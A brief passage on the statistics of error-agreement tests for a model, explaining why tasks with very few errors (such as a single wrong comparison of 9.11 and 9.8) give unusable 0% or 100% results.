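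The test therefore needs a reasonable number of errors. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because the model had made only seven errors on one and five on the other. If true error agreement is 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 225 errors and about 10 with 20. With a single error, such as a wrong comparison of 9.11 and 9.8, the result can only be 0% or 100%.
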